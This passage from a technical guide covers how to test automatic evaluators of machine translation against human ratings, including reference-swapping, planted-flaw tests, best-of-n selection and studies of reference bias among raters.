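The evaluator orders 42 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 93%, and its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.99. Among the best four systems, it orders only three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Its one large error is underrating A by six points, which puts A behind B, C and D but still ahead of every weaker system. The other 39 pairs all differ by at least six points in human score, so small errors don't reverse them, and they account for most of the 93%.

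If the evaluator's errors are independent of quality, its correlation with quality is

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q is the spread of quality among the systems compared and σ_e is the spread of the errors. With errors of three points, the correlation is 0.99 when quality has a spread of 18 points and 0.32 when it has a spread of one. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there is much less difference for it to detect.

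Low agreement with human raters on the best systems' outputs therefore counts against the evaluator only if other people agree with those raters more often on the same outputs. If a second group of raters agrees with the first on 65% of pairs and the evaluator agrees with the first on only 52%, the evaluator is at fault. If both figures are near 50%, the outputs may be equally good, or the ratings may be too noisy to separate them. The team should also pick the top systems using half of the inputs and measure agreement on the other half. Otherwise, the same chance errors in the ratings will affect both which systems are picked and which ranking is treated as correct.

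Comparing four systems by their average scores gives only six pairs, so it is better to compare their outputs on each source. With 200 sources, that gives 1,200 pairs. Rating each of the 800 outputs twice would take about 80 hours at three minutes per rating.

Real metrics show the same weakness. Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT's 2025 contest. Among these translations, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. The three metrics had correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87 on the full pool of candidates for 2026, mostly because they all scored usable translations higher than broken ones.

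MetricX's lead may be smaller than it looks. The 1,409 translations cover seven language pairs, and each pair's average MetricX score correlates with its average human score at about 0.82. Some of the 0.50 correlation therefore probably reflects differences between languages, which don't help anyone choose between two translations of the same paragraph.

### Swap in weaker and stronger references

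A team can test an evaluator that reads a reference by rescoring the same outputs with a stronger set of references, written by careful professionals, and a weaker set, which a small model can write, while keeping the raters' verdicts fixed. Swapping one set for an equally good one will also reverse the evaluator's preference on some pairs of outputs because the wording differs, so the team should measure how often that happens. If swapping equally good sets reverses 30 of 300 pairs and swapping the stronger set for the weaker one reverses 75, the quality of the references accounts for much of the change.

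An evaluator's judgments should change somewhat with the quality of its reference, since a better reference should bring them closer to the raters'. The evaluator fails most clearly if it agrees with the raters less when it reads a weak reference than when it reads none. It can also fail on particular outputs by ranking them higher because they share the weak reference's omissions. Varying the reference's quality is a milder and more realistic test than replacing the reference with an unrelated one. It also gives a cleaner comparison than WMT's 2025 results, because those for strong and weak references came from different languages. The main cost is commissioning fifty answers, and the outputs need no new ratings.

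A reference's wording can matter a great deal even when its quality doesn't change. In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018) counted the edits needed to turn the outputs of nine systems into a reference. From Dutch to German, matching an independent human translation took 66 edits per 100 words, but matching a professional's correction of the output itself took only 30. More than half of the apparent errors were differences that a translator saw no need to correct. Corrected outputs make inexpensive references for this test, but they favour the system they came from, so that system shouldn't be among those compared.

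### Plant known flaws in outputs that beat the reference

To test an evaluator, researchers can take an output y⁺ that raters preferred to its reference r and make a copy y⁻ with one serious error, such as a wrong number, a reversed negation or an invented detail. A person should confirm that y⁻ is worse than r. The evaluator should then rank y⁺ first, r second and y⁻ last.

| Evaluator's order | Likely fault |
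|---|---|
| y⁺, r, y⁻ | none found |
| r, y⁺, y⁻ | detects the error but not the improvement |
| y⁺, y⁻, r | gives the error too little weight |
| r, with y⁺ and y⁻ tied | detects neither |

For the shop sign, y⁺ adds "except on Sundays" to the reference r, and y⁻ adds "except on Mondays". BLEU gives y⁺ and y⁻ the same score, lower than r's, as in the last row. For hybrid evaluators such as COMET and MetricX, this test measures something not yet measured, which is how they score an output only slightly better than a good reference.

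The team also needs copies with harmless rewording, because an evaluator that penalizes every edit would otherwise seem to detect every flaw. A model can write the copies, and a person can check 100 of them in about eight hours, at five minutes each. If all 100 contain the same type of flaw and the evaluator catches every one, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 3%.

An evaluator can miss errors that a person would notice immediately. Lavie and colleagues examined translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100, many of them in the wrong language, dialect or script. They measured detection with F1, which balances the share of bad translations that were flagged against the share of flagged translations that were bad. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and the version of TASER without references 23%. For Egyptian Arabic,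 most metrics scored between 76% and 84%, but a control metric that did not take the translation as input also scored 76%, because bad translations were so common that flagging nearly everything produced a high F1. A team should therefore run such a control on its own planted flaws.

### Select from larger and larger samples

Planted flaws cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. Best-of-n selection is a way to look for the others. For each of 100 inputs, a tester samples 256 outputs and records which one the evaluator ranks highest among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Raters then judge the selected outputs without knowing which sample size each came from.

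The evaluator fails the test if its score keeps rising while the human ratings level off or fall. The largest sample size at which ratings still rise is a reasonable limit for selection. The test also exposes rare flaws that a random sample of rated outputs would probably miss. If one output in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it the top score in any sample, about 23 of the 100 winners from samples of 256 will have that flaw.

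The test needs 25,600 outputs and as many evaluator calls. People judge fewer than five different winners per input on average, because each larger sample includes the smaller one and has the same winner a quarter of the time. The total is about 400 different outputs, or 1,200 ratings with three raters per output. A team can reduce the number of ratings further by having people rate only the winners from samples of 1, 16 and 256, and using a second evaluator for the rest.

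The second evaluator must come from an unrelated family. COMET did not detect the damage caused by training with a related metric, and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked far higher in automatic evaluations than with human raters. Evaluators with different names can still share weaknesses. Kanojia and colleagues caution that CometKiwi and XCOMET share a lineage, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A team can check for shared weaknesses by converting both evaluators' scores to the human rating scale, subtracting the human ratings, and correlating the resulting errors. Each evaluator's errors should be measured against a different human rater, because otherwise one rater's mistakes will appear in both sets of errors.

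There is little published evidence for this step. Kanojia and colleagues chose among up to 26 translations and later had human ratings of the winners, but they didn't vary the number of candidates, so their data can't show at what number quality would have started to fall. An evaluator that passes with 256 candidates has been tested under only a limited amount of optimization, a KL distance of about 4.5. If reinforcement learning takes the policy further than that, the team needs new ratings at intervals during training.

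### When a metric agrees with raters better than raters do

All five tests treat human verdicts as correct. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) examined how far that assumption holds in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* They took one set of professional error ratings as the standard, then ranked other human raters alongside metrics by how well they agreed with it. No rater contributed to both the standard and the ratings being ranked. The table shows accuracy in percent, with two separate groups of raters in every year but the last.

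| Test set | Humans, ranking systems | Leading metric | Humans, single translations | Leading metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 90.4 and 96.5 | 86.8 | 56.8 and 58.9 | 51.7 |
| English to German, 2022 | 92.6 and 94.5 | 94.9 | 55.6 and 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 95.2 and 95.5 | 93.2 | 51.7 and 52.9 | 54.6 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

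The people were clearly ahead in 2020 but not afterwards. In 2024, the metric that ranked systems best was a version of CometKiwi, which doesn't use reference translations.

A metric can beat a single rater in this way and still be less accurate than a small panel of raters. Suppose each rater's score is true quality plus independent noise with the same spread as true quality. Any two raters then correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with true quality at 0.71. If a metric correlates with the standard rater at 0.60, and its errors are unrelated to that rater's, then it correlates with true quality at 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85, which is higher than any single rater. But the average of three raters correlates with true quality at 0.87, slightly higher than the metric.

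The metric's errors may also be related to the rater's. Proietti and colleagues point out that a higher rank could mean closer alignment with one rating scheme, or with the particular people who supplied the standard. One research group reached exceptionally high agreement by optimizing a metric to match those people. The 2024 human baseline is at a disadvantage because its raters used a different scheme from the standard. The measure for single translations also seems to favour continuous scores, which metrics give but people usually don't.

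Some of the tests may have been too easy. A metric that used only the translation did as well as the 2024 human baseline at ranking systems, and better on single translations. Nobody can check whether a translation is faithful without the source or a reference, so most of the remaining differences may have been small matters of fluency. In another 2023 test, from English to German, most of the human raters tied with BLEU, though that set had only 145 segments.

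Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim human parity, and the evidence supports them. But their results show that a single rating per output is too weak a standard for judging a modern metric. They suggest using harder texts, more segments, and several ratings per translation, which raters then reconcile into a consensus. In the tests above, the extra ratings would help most on the top outputs, which ordinary ratings are least able to tell apart.

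### Whether raters should see the reference

If human raters see a reference, it may limit their verdicts in the same way the team is trying to detect in the evaluator. Researchers have disputed the size of this effect for a decade. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) reported in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation* that a reference strongly biases raters. Twenty-five people scored the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations. Five saw the Chinese, and the rest worked in four groups, each using a different human translation as the reference. Agreement beyond chance was 0.197 between raters who saw the same reference and 0.163 between raters who saw different ones.

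*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) found errors in that analysis. Its margins of error were too narrow, and the corrected margins overlapped. The researchers then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing the reference. Crowd workers scored the original output twice, once against the ordinary reference and once against its own correction. If the reference biased the scores, an output that was good but unlike the reference should have done much worse on the first comparison. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish, and the researchers found no significant bias.

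That result may not hold for strong systems. Machine translations at the time ranged from poor to good, and when quality varies that much, a high correlation can hide an evaluator's errors on the best outputs, as it did for the ten systems.

Bentivogli and colleagues then used a larger dataset, with 603 sentences, two language directions and nine systems. Linguists scored every output both with the source and with a reference. The table shows how strongly these scores correlate with two counts of edits.

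| Raters saw | Edits to the nearest of nine corrected outputs | Edits to the independent reference |
|---|---|---|
| The source | 0.55 and 0.53 | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| The reference | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.36 and 0.36 |

Raters who saw the reference gave scores that tracked similarity to it much more closely, and the amount of necessary correction less closely, than the scores of raters who saw the source. The translators who made the corrections worked from the source, which may favour the source-based raters on the correction measure but can't explain the difference on similarity. This is the best evidence in the dispute, and it supports Fomicheva and Specia's conclusion better than their own data did.

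The bias can also distort comparisons with people. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) looks at a 2019 German-to-English contest in which raters judged translations against a reference. The organisers entered a second human translation to represent people. Raters may have penalised it for differing from the reference, which could have helped the best machine translation seem equally good.

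In summarization, there is a reasonable case for the opposite choice, using a reference, because readers differ over what belongs in a summary and the reference specifies it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) used references because they make the task more constrained. Annotators split each reference into small facts and marked which of them a summary contained. *QAPyramid* (2024) describes protocols of this kind as more reproducible than scoring summaries directly, although annotators still divide the text into facts of different sizes.

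Annotators can reach the same verdict and all be wrong. The method assumes that the reference contains all the important information and nothing else, so every annotator will deny credit for an important fact missing from the reference. When outputs may be better than the references, raters should judge them against the source. They can still use a reference to find facts to check, as long as they confirm those facts in the source.

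### Accuracy and fluency in the ratings

An overall human score can also mostly reflect one quality without showing which. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter et al., 2025) divides the errors that professionals marked in WMT translations into adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. The overall score is roughly the sum of the two, so the ranking depends more on whichever varies more between systems. Across five test sets from 2023 and 2024, the variance was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

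Ranking systems by adequacy alone matched the overall order for 96% of system pairs, compared with 76% for fluency alone. The adequacy and fluency rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of pairs, and a metric can agree with only one of them in those cases. Standard meta-evaluation therefore favours metrics that track adequacy, as current metrics generally do.

This preference is partly deliberate, because raters consider errors of meaning more serious. The rest depends on which systems are in the test. When Shayegh and colleagues added artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, adequacy's agreement with the overall ranking fell from 96% to 80%, while fluency's agreement with it hardly changed, at 73%.

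If the best systems in a team's own test all convey the meaning correctly, they will differ mostly in fluency, and a metric that did well in WMT's tests may not have been tested much on that. Training on that metric could even make the writing less natural while improving adequacy only slightly. Raters should therefore score fluency and adequacy separately, and the team should measure how well the metric agrees with them on each when comparing its best systems.
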